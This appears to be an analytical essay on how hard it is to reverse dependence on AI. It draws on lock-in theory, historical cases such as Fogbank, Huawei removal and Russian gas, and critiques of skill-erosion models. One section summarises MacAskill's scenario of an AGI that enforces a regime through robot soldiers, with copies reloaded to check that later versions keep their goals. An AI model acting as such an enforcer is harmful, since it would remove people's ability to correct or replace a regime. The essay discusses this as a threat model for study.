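These obstacles are much harder to overcome when they occur together. For example, Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial countries had become locked into fossil fuels because their technology and institutions had developed around each other, forming what he called a techno-institutional complex.

In 1885 the petrol car seemed the least promising alternative to the horse, behind steam and electric vehicles, because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap, since it was then a by-product of making kerosene for lamps. Chance also favoured petrol when towns closed the horse troughs that steam cars used for water, and when a race in 1895 led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol engines. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better, and countries built roads and petrol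 stations for them. Someone who wants to give up driving today may find it hard because their suburb has no bus and no shop within walking distance.

Seto and colleagues distinguish lock-in through infrastructure, institutions and behaviour, and warn that when people try to loosen one, the others may make that harder. Even lock-in through infrastructure depends partly on human decisions. According to one estimate they cite, the world's existing power stations would emit another 98 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for 20 years in total, 307 billion if each ran for 40, and 578 billion if each ran for 60. Governments can close power stations early, but the owners lose money they had expected to make, and will probably fight the decision.

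Unruh described carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Unruh (2002) argued that escaping it may take forces from outside the system, and SEI's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* gives the 1973 oil embargo as an example. Learning effects have since begun to help alternatives to fossil fuels. Governments subsidised solar power when it was expensive, manufacturers gained experience, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s.

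This is encouraging for the climate but less so for people who want to stop depending on AI. Countries are leaving fossil fuels for a newer technology that keeps getting cheaper. A country that went back from AI to human work would be returning to an older method, whose costs, such as training doctors, are unlikely to fall by 90 per cent in a decade.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

David Collingridge described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow. Deskilling from AI presents the same problem, because a fifteen-year study of how AI affects doctors' skills would report its results after a whole generation had trained with it.

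The dilemma has exceptions, since people sometimes foresee a harm early and sometimes remove a technology late, as they did with leaded petrol. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would be easy to correct if they went wrong, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he didn't think would solve the problem.

Economists have worked out how to measure the value of keeping such a choice open, which they call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area that nobody could restore. Claude Henry independently published a similar argument the same year.

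Suppose a hospital gains £10 million by adopting an AI system this year. Next year it has a 70 per cent chance of gaining another £10 million and a 30 per cent chance of losing £40 million because the system turns out to be harmful and nobody can do the work without it.

| What the hospital does | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Adopts AI now without a fallback | 10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = 5 |
| Waits a year and adopts AI only if it proves safe | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
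| Adopts AI now with a fallback that prevents the loss | 10 + (0.7 × 10) = 17, minus the cost of the fallback |

Waiting is worth 7, because the hospital can still decide once it knows more. Adopting now without a fallback is worth only 5, but a manager who compared it only with never adopting, which is worth 0, would go ahead. A fallback adds 12 to the value of adopting now, bringing it to 17 before the fallback's cost, so a hospital that is able to wait shouldn't pay more than 10 for it. If the fallback prevented the loss only half the time, the total before its cost would be 11.

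If the chance of harm were below 25 per cent, the hospital would do better to adopt the AI immediately than to wait, even without a fallback. Waiting helps only if the hospital learns something in the meantime. It might learn from hospitals that have already adopted the system, but if every hospital waited, none would find out whether their staff lost skills, so a few would have to go first, preferably with good fallbacks.

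The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If patients bore 30 of the 40 and the hospital only 10, a fallback would save the hospital an expected 3, and 12 in total. A hospital that cared only about its own budget would refuse to pay 5 for it. Unless patients or the government covered the difference, that would be an avoidable error of the kind Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare.

### Could AI make a state of affairs last forever?

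Some writers worry about lock-in on a far larger scale. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, though he adds that it doesn't sharply distinguish lock-in from other path dependence.

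By this definition, lock-in can happen long before anyone feels its effects. Suppose a country has a 50 per cent chance of still having surgeons in 2100 who can operate without AI. Then it closes the last school that teaches this skill, and the chance falls to 2 per cent. The closure locks in the loss of the skill, even though surgeons who trained there may keep operating for another 30 years.

MacAskill argues that AI could make some states of affairs last far longer than any in the past. Past rulers lost control because they died, their successors had other goals, their subjects rebelled, foreigners invaded, or new technology upset their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people, might remove most of these causes. A dominant world power could train an AGI to enforce a particular constitution and put it in charge of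 robot soldiers and police. The power could store copies of the AGI in many places in case someone destroyed one. If later versions changed as they learned, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

The rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. If they could hold on to power for ten years, they might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that caution could lead to more caution in the same way. A country that paused its most advanced AI development for a month might discover during that month that it needed another.

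The obvious objection is the historical record. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. The Soviet Union lasted 69. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have typically survived for only about 19 years. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that change is slowing down. MacAskill's case for that relies on technologies that nobody has yet built or tested over long periods. The original AGI would also have to judge situations that its makers had never imagined. His argument is fairly convincing for a regime that lasts much longer than it otherwise would, since its robot soldiers would not mutiny, but much more speculative for one that lasts millions of years.

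Even when a dominant technology is replaced, people may not go back to the alternative they gave up. The video format VHS beat its rival Betamax in the 1980s and seemed secure, but it lost its market to DVDs and then to streaming. Film fans never returned to Betamax. People may likewise stop depending on today's AI because they have come to depend on something newer.

Arthur, David and Unruh wrote about technologies that people keep using because leaving is expensive or because they can't coordinate a switch, even if nobody particularly wants to stay. Their ideas therefore apply to dependence on AI. Collingridge's dilemma and the option-value argument also apply, as they do to any decision that is hard to reverse. MacAskill, Finnveden and colleagues are mainly concerned with values and regimes, which may persist because someone powerful wants them to and stops others from changing them. MacAskill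 thinks it matters much more which values last than whether a particular regime does.

A country could depend on AI in every hospital, as it does on electricity, and still vote out a government that managed the AI badly. But dependence would strengthen a dictator if the same AI ran both the police and the hospitals, because people couldn't shut it down to stop the police without putting patients at risk.

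## What did it cost to reverse dependence in the past?

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm stopped using software that had done some of its most complicated work. Its accountants overlooked part of that work for months, needed help from the software's maker, and were still relearning two years later. This is the closest known precedent for an organisation giving up AI it has come to depend on. Other precedents come from weapons plants, navies, phone networks and gas markets, where people had to recover a lost skill or replace a supplier, sometimes at far greater expense than planned.

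### An accounting firm drops its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. The firm, given the pseudonym AccComp, has almost 1,000 employees, and the software handled its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These lose value every year, but Finnish accounting rules and tax rules can treat the loss differently. If no one keeps track of the difference, errors pile up until hardly anyone can trace them. The software tracked it and filled in the tax forms. It could also show how it arrived at its figures, but the accountants seldom looked.

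The firm's managers replaced the old system with a general accounting system because they wanted one standard platform. The accountants asked for the missing functions but couldn't name them all because, as one said, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically". The managers left out the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation because they considered it a luxury. Nobody did this by hand because nobody knew it needed doing.

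*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of what followed. Some months after the managers dropped the software, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. The firm had relied on one accountant to keep everyone's knowledge up to date, and that person had left soon after the change. Consultants from the software's maker had to trace the error and produce correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without the consultants' help.

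The accountants then studied tax law, solved example cases together and wrote their own manuals. They could still open old client files in the discontinued software, so they compared its figures with their own and rebuilt its forms in Excel. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One had never handled fixed assets without the software, so she was learning much of the work for the first time. Another had handled fixed assets as a sideline and now spent most of her time on them. The firm later began automating some repetitive steps again, but expected its staff to understand them.

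Neither paper estimates the cost of the recovery, and both rely on people's memories rather than tests of skill. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves. The papers also differ on how long the firm had used the software. The earlier one gives more than a decade, while the later one dates the software's introduction to 2008, which makes it seven years.

A firm that gave up AI might find it harder to recover this way. The old software followed tax rules that a patient accountant could reconstruct from its output. A language model that had settled insurance claims would leave behind thousands of decisions but no formula, and the supplier might have retired the model.

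*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the loss of human judgement and expertise that persists after an organisation withdraws an AI system. Managers often assume that these abilities will return by themselves. Frimpong supports the idea with the Finnish case and older research on automation, so the paper adds a useful term more than new evidence. It also describes "procedural debris", the routines designed around an AI system that staff keep following after it is gone. For example, an insurer might rehire its clerks but still expect them to settle each claim in the four minutes allowed for checking when the AI was in use.

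### How fast do organisations forget?

Factories usually need fewer hours to build each aircraft or ship as they gain experience, but they can lose that experience when production slows down. Lanier Benkard estimated in 2000 that Lockheed, which built the TriStar airliner, lost about 39 per cent of its accumulated experience with the plane each year. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that an American shipyard in the Second World War would lose about 97 per cent of its experience if it stopped building for a year.

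Suppose that a factory needs 20 per cent fewer hours per unit each time its experience doubles, and that it then closes for a year. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, it would need about 17 per cent more hours per unit when it reopened. At the shipyard rate, it would need three times as many as before it closed.

The shipyard figure is probably much too high. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used the original records in the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, perhaps none. Thompson used the records to account for changes in what the yards were building, because a yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, which can look like forgetting.

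Service organisations also lose what they have learned. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) found that ambulance companies lost experience because staff got out of practice and because staff left, and that departures mattered about twice as much. A hospital that kept its experienced doctors but let them use AI might therefore lose less experience than one that replaced them, even if neither hospital did any work without AI.

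All these studies measure efficiency. A shipyard that needs three times as many hours can still build ships if its customers can wait and pay. But some organisations have completely lost the ability to make something they once made.

### The material nobody could make

Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. The United States stopped making it around the end of the 1980s and decided in 2000 to start again, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, no longer knew how to make it. Government auditors quoted by Fox News found that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

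The NNSA knew that this was one of the biggest risks in its plan to refurbish the warheads. According to the GAO audit *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA planned to reduce the risk by building a new plant early, practising in an existing pilot plant while it waited, and considering a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, the NNSA didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and it didn't develop a substitute until a late stage.

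Engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank in March 2007, but the material failed its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The NNSA had planned to finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007, and that month it made Fogbank one of its top priorities. The agency said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. It finished the first warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending $69 million on the production problems.

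"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the original raw material had contained an impurity that modern purification removed, and that Fogbank didn't form properly without it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew would have left it out.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that documents couldn't replace the tacit knowledge of people who design nuclear weapons. Designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement acquired by working with experienced colleagues. If one generation stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, the next would have to partly reinvent them. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that countries took years to build their first bomb even when they had a lot of information about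 earlier ones. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, yet Britain needed almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test.

Britain also had to build reactors to make plutonium, so a lack of know-how explains only part of that time. People who try to recover a lost technique have one advantage over its inventors, because they know it can work. The engineers who remade Fogbank could keep looking for their mistake without wondering whether the material could be made.

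Lost knowledge caused only part of the trouble with Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management mattered at least as much, and GAO says the NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its own precautions. But the $69 million covers only the production problems, not the full cost of starting again. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now describes mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge as part of its work.

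### Steering by the stars again

The US Naval Academy recovered a skill much more easily. It dropped celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars to locate a ship, from its required courses in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because the Navy worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

The Academy could do this with little effort because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill and the US Naval Observatory still published the tables that navigators need. The new lessons took only a few hours per student. That is enough to learn the principle, but probably not enough practice to find a position quickly from a rolling deck.

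The Navy also kept GPS and only restored a fallback, so its ships could operate as usual while officers learned to use it. A hospital could do the same by having its doctors read some scans without AI. The accountants in Finland, by contrast, had to relearn their work while clients were waiting for it.

### Replacing Huawei and Russian gas

Governments that distrust a supplier usually want to replace it without giving up what it supplies. In 2020 the United States passed a law to help phone companies, many of them small and rural, replace equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The phone companies first estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. By 2022 the estimate for approved applications had risen to $4.98 billion, so the money covered less than 40 per cent. The law gave each company a year from its first payment to finish the work, but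 many asked for more time. Some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress did not agree to provide the missing $3 billion until December 2024.

In 2020, Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT, the largest company, estimated its own cost at about £500 million. The deadline for the core of the network, which controls the rest, was January 2023. The government later extended it to December 2023, but BT still missed it for a small part of its traffic.

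Other companies made equivalent equipment, so nobody had to rediscover how a phone network works. But engineers still had to visit thousands of masts while customers kept making calls. Early 5G equipment also had to work closely with the 4G equipment already on the mast, so replacing one often meant replacing both.

Europe's move away from Russian gas was faster and far more expensive. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Commission proposed cutting these imports by two thirds within the year and ending them well before 2030. They fell by more than two thirds, from about 150 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 43 billion in 2023, a year later than planned, then rose to about 52 billion in 2024. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end them by late 2027.

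Europe reduced its dependence on Russian gas by buying more from Norway and the United States and by using less. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, less than a year after deciding to build it. But wholesale gas prices briefly rose to more than ten times their usual pre-crisis level. By mid-2023, EU governments had set aside about €540 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel. That is about €1,200 per person.

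This sum is a poor measure of what the exit cost, because gas prices had started rising before the invasion and Russia cut off much of the supply itself. Much of the money also went from taxpayers to consumers, who were often the same people. Countries outside Europe suffered too. Pakistan, for example, struggled to buy liquefied gas in 2022 because European buyers could pay more, and it had power cuts.

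Europe largely ended its dependence on Russian gas, partly by depending more on the United States, which by 2024 was supplying almost half of the EU's liquefied gas. Similarly, a company that replaces one AI supplier with another comes to depend on the new one.

### When governments took AI away

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The block was an early test of what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

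The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the coding platform GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, suggested that the Italians' output fell by half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while more people looked for ways to get around the ban. A later analysis of more than 36,000 people found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

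The later study is better evidence because it is larger and also examines quality. But ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, so few Italians are likely to have lost a skill or dismissed a colleague because of it. People could also still use other AI tools or disguise their location. The ban therefore shows what happens when people lose a convenient new tool, but provides little evidence about dependence.

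In 2026 the US government tried to stop using one AI supplier, Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. The Defense Department and agencies in a similar position got six months, even though the government was calling Anthropic a security risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in late March, so the six months is only the government's estimate of how long a replacement would take.

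An office chatbot is easy to replace because its users can ask the new one the same questions. Replacing a model that helps analysts with classified information takes longer, since the department has to approve the new model, connect it to secret databases and test it. Nobody in either case proposed that staff go back to working without AI.

Companies would find the same difference when replacing an AI model. One that uses a model for simple tasks can replace it quickly and without any physical work, but one that has trained the model on its own data and built dozens of products around it would need much longer. If the old model was cheap, the extra price of its replacement could also exceed the cost of switching.

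### Why some returns were easier

The cases differ too much in scale for their costs to be comparable, but they suggest what made a return slow or fast.

| Case | What had survived | Time | Cost | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accounting firm | Some experienced staff, old client files | Clear progress after about two years; no plan beforehand | Staff time, training, consultants | The old software's maker |
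| Fogbank | A few records | First warhead planned for September 2007, finished in September 2008 | $69 million for production problems | Little possible, because the material is secret |
| Celestial navigation | Books, tables, teachers elsewhere | A few hours per student | Small | The merchant marine had kept the skill |
| Huawei and ZTE in the US | Working networks | One year per company planned; many needed longer | $1.8 billion expected, $4.98 billion by 2022 | Other manufacturers, public money |
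| Huawei in Britain | Working networks | Core due in January 2023, not quite finished by December; the rest due by the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion expected | Other manufacturers |
| Russian gas | Most pipelines and terminals | Two-thirds cut planned for 2022, reached in 2023 | €540 billion in aid, only partly due to the exit | Norway, the US and other sellers |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Nearly all skills | Four weeks without it | Unclear, probably small | Other AI tools |
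| Anthropic at the State Department | The chatbot and its users | Days | Unknown | OpenAI |

Outside help seems to have mattered most. The Navy could learn from merchant officers, Europe could buy gas from Norway, and the accountants could ask the software's maker, which still understood the rules. The NNSA had almost nobody to ask, and it needed years to make a material it had produced before. Surviving knowledge isn't always enough. Sri Lanka's farmers knew how to farm without chemical fertiliser but couldn't find enough of any substitute.

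The first organisations to give up AI may have an easier time than the last, because they can still find people who know how to do the work. An insurer that wants human clerks in 2027 can recruit them from competitors or ask retired clerks to train new ones. If every insurer has used AI for twenty years, there may be no one to recruit, and the AI's maker may never have employed anyone who could settle a claim.

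A plan helped only when people carried it out. The accounting firm had no plan because its managers didn't know what they were giving up. The NNSA had a sensible plan but neglected it.

### Attempts that leave no record

These cases probably make reversing dependence look easier than it is, because people write more about attempts that succeed. A company that tries to leave its AI supplier and fails may renew the contract, and outsiders would think it was satisfied. Other companies never try because the first cost estimate puts them off.

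Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discovered even the Finnish case by accident. They had gone to the firm to ask about automation in general, and the accountants mentioned that they were struggling. The researchers note that managers would be wary of telling outsiders that their staff had lost essential skills.

Frimpong found a similar gap in what we know about Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it favoured men. Journalists reported why the company dropped the tool, but no independent account describes how its recruiters worked afterwards. Much more is known about the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, because parliament investigated after the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The authority stopped using the algorithm in 2019, but by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received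 compensation.

Failed reversals are easier to find among public bodies. The city of Munich spent about ten years moving some 15,000 computers from Microsoft Windows to the free system Linux, and said in 2013 that it had succeeded. In 2017 the city council voted to go back to Windows. Staff had complained about programs that didn't work well together, though supporters of Linux blamed politics and poor organisation.

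Some easy reversals may also have gone unrecorded. A firm that cancels a disappointing chatbot and carries on as before has no reason to announce it, and no researcher would write a case study about it. But such a firm probably never depended on the chatbot. For organisations that have lost their fallback, the two years in Finland are more likely to be too low an estimate than too high, because that firm had a narrow task to relearn and a supplier willing to help.

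## Do mathematical models show a point of no return?

Several mathematical models of AI dependence contain a point of no return, but it follows from untested assumptions. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes the boldest claims. It argues that human capability collapses abruptly once AI is good enough. It also argues that a society that delegated its work for a decade would need centuries to recover, but its equations don't support this.

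### Two equations

The model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. K is the AI's capability compared with a human expert's. The first equation describes how human capability changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, at a rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn slowly when they know almost nothing, because they have little to build on, and when they are near full competence, because little is left to learn. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets them start learning again from nothing, for example through schools. The second part is forgetting, at a rate β, which gets faster the more they delegate. In the paper's simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03, so people with a capability of 0.8 who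 delegate half their tasks gain about 0.004 per time step through practice and lose 0.012 through disuse.

The second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H), and they respond to this gap at a rate γ. They also delegate more when others do. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of this social pressure.

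When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no capability left. Which state they reach depends on where they start.

### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some random variation and an AI that was unavailable in 5 per cent of steps. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90, and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold near 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that giving prey more food can destabilise the balance between predators and prey.

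The equations themselves have no threshold at 0.85. For any K below 1, people who start close enough to full capability and delegate little enough will keep it. The paper attributes the lower threshold to random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary between the two states. But the simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks. An AI with a K above 0.8 is therefore better than the average person from the first step, so the threshold probably depends partly on these starting values.

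It is also unclear how to measure K for a real AI system. Park and colleagues use scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, which put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. By that measure, AI crossed the threshold years ago. But if K were the share of freelance projects that an AI completes as well as a professional, even Claude Fable 5.2 would score only 0.41.

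AI failures help people in this model because they force people to practise. With K at 0.9, capability ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI has a similar effect, with capability ending at 0.305 instead of 0.159. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but people who started at 0.8 still lose more than half of it. They have to do 40 per cent of their tasks without AI to end above 0.5. Practice plausibly helps, but the simulations leave out the harm people would suffer while the AI was down.

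### How long would recovery take?

Suppose the AI is withdrawn and people have to do everything themselves, so that D is 0. They stop forgetting, and the first equation becomes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time they need to get from no capability to half is the integral of dH / [α(H + ε)(1 − H)] from 0 to 0.5:

t = (1/α) × ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε] / (1 + ε)

With ε at 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.62, and dividing it by 1.01 gives 4.58. Recovery to half capability therefore takes about 4.6/α steps, or 92 when α is 0.05. Park and colleagues give about 2,000 steps, or 1/(αε), which is how long people would need to reach full capability if they kept learning at their initial rate. But people learn faster as they have more to build on. By the time H reaches 0.1, they are learning about ten times as fast as at the start.

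The paper's sensitivity test contradicts the figure of 2,000. When ε rises 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time falls by a factor of 2.8, from 77.8 steps to 28.0. If recovery took 1/(αε) steps, the time would have fallen by a factor of 25. The integral gives almost exactly both of the paper's recovery times if people start from a capability of 0.01.

Losing capability is also slow in this model. People who delegate everything take about 154 steps to fall from full capability to 0.01. Without AI, they would then recover to 0.5 in 78 steps and to 0.9 in 121. If the decline took ten years, they would regain half their capability in about five years and 90 per cent in about eight.

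This assumes that people stop delegating, which they wouldn't do by themselves in the model. Near the fully dependent state, any small drop in delegation disappears at a rate of γK + δ. If the AI became useless and K fell to 0, the rate would still be δ, so people without any skill would keep handing their work to an AI that couldn't do it, only because everyone else did. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using software that had stopped working. Without the social-pressure term, the dependent state would not be stable at K = 0. If the AI still works, people who have lost their skills have a good reason to keep using it, but they could relearn the work if they had to.

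### Weeks or centuries

Since recovery takes about 4.6/α, the claim that it would take centuries depends on the learning rate. The paper uses three very different ones.

| Learning rate α | Where the paper uses it | Time from no capability to half, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per session, week or month | Students, doctors, GPS users and pilots | 4.6 sessions, weeks or months |
| 0.05 per step | Simulations | 92 steps |
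| 0.013 per year | National school scores | About 350 years |

Only the last rate gives a time measured in centuries. It comes from the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. At this rate, a country's average can never rise by more than about 2.6 points a year. But a student gains roughly 20 points in one year, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. A child who learned at the fitted rate would need almost 400 years to reach the average level of 15-year-olds in 2003.

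The rate is so low because PISA tests different students each time. It measures how quickly a school system's results change from one group of 15-year-olds to the next, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a nurse could relearn to calculate doses. A country that had lost all its teachers in some subject would take longer to recover than one nurse, but there is no reason to think it would take 350 years.

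### What the data can support

Park and colleagues calculated forgetting rates for students, doctors, GPS users and pilots, each from a single reported decline. A formula with one adjustable number can match any single decline, so the match isn't evidence for the model, and they acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom". Some of the declines also don't measure forgetting. For example, the students who had used a chatbot did worse than other students, rather than worse than they had done before.

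The calculation also leaves out learning, even though the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. With the learning rate of 1 that the paper assumes for them, the full equation would predict that they lost only about 4 per cent of their capability, rather than the 21 per cent the calculation was meant to reproduce.

The school scores provide more data, with 102 results from 15 countries. But Park and colleagues use the share of people online as their measure of delegation, so they treat a country where 97 per cent of people use the internet as one that delegates 97 per cent of its mathematics. The scores also end in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't establish what caused the decline.

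The paper reports that its model beats simpler models because it explains the scores with only three parameters, while they need 16 or 30. The comparison uses BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The model's BIC is 521, against 547 and 541 for the simpler ones. However, the three parameters don't include the separate starting level that the model needs for each of the 15 countries. Without those levels, it would predict lower scores for Finland than for Indonesia, where far fewer people were online. Counting them as parameters would raise its BIC to about 590, worse than both simpler models.

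Newer results don't fit the model well either. Mathematics scores fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025 across 35 OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. At the fitted forgetting rate, scores in the model would fall by less than 6 points in three years, even if students delegated everything. Chatbot use might explain the faster decline, but science scores didn't fall.

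Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", and say that existing evidence doesn't support the model's sudden collapse or its two stable states. They are less careful about the timescale of centuries.

### Staying stuck when skills can return

People can remain dependent on AI even if they could relearn everything quickly. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models people who work either with or without AI and tend to copy whoever does better. In the model, those who have lost all their skill relearn fastest at the beginning.

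Suppose an expert's unaided work is worth 100. Experts start using AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 100. But once everyone has lost their skills, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 32. The first people to return produce very little, and most give up before they have relearned enough for others to copy them. If people relearned twice as fast, the threshold for returning would be 49 instead of 32. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect either threshold, though faster forgetting makes it easier to slip into dependence.

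A temporary advantage can therefore have lasting effects. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work from 60 to 120, as a period of low prices might, and then set it back to 60. The simulated people returned to working without AI if the increase lasted 15 time units, but kept using AI if it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units are about four months. These figures are only illustrations, because the model isn't fitted to data.

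Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, found a similar trap. Their model also accounts for AI-assisted work losing value when everyone's looks alike, which discourages people from using AI. If AI output became more varied, this effect would weaken. In one example, people would then give up AI-assisted work only once its value fell to 65 per cent of that of expert work, instead of 79 per cent.

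The people in both models copy others and don't plan ahead, whereas a hospital could pay its doctors while they relearned, or have a whole department switch back at once. Returning is technically possible in these models, but the burden of relearning and the difficulty of acting together stand in the way.

A model needs a stronger assumption to produce a trap that persists after the AI is gone. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that people rebuild their ability to handle unfamiliar problems much more slowly when little of it remains. In the main example, the rate depends on the square of what is left, so a group with a tenth of its full ability rebuilds at about a hundredth of the speed. With the numbers in that example, a group that falls below about 5 per cent of full ability loses it faster than it can rebuild it, even without AI. That threshold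 is low, and extra training could lift the group back above it.

This assumption is plausible for an organisation that has lost its mentors and records, as the makers of Fogbank had. It is less plausible for one person, since people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it.

### Sahoo's reversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea to governments. The "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise through their normal processes, because doing so would cost too much compared with using AI. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

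The published equation multiplies an institution's capacity each year by 1 minus its losses. An institution that delegates everything loses 8 per cent a year through delegation and another 9 per cent through disuse. Nothing in the equation can increase capacity, so the simulations can't test whether recovery is possible. Yet one of the reforms Sahoo simulates leads to a recovery, which this equation can't produce.

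The two loss rates come from research on subjects such as outsourcing and individual memory, not from governments that had handed decisions to AI. Sahoo also cites American federal spending on prevention, which supposedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered. But the paper gives the 2007 figure as about 86 per cent of all federal spending. Total federal spending that year was around $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion would have been less than 6 per cent of it. The threshold is a useful concept and might exist, but the simulations provide no evidence that it does.

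### Measurements that would test the models

The most useful experiment would take AI away from people who had used it for different lengths of time and then test them regularly. If Lambiotte is right about relearning, they would improve fastest at the start. In the model by Park and colleagues, people who had lost nearly all their skill would improve slowly at first and then speed up. Battu suggests retraining a randomly chosen subset, which could show whether some initial help is enough for people who don't recover on their own. Battu also proposes bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes. If only current use matters, the groups should do equally well on unfamiliar problems.

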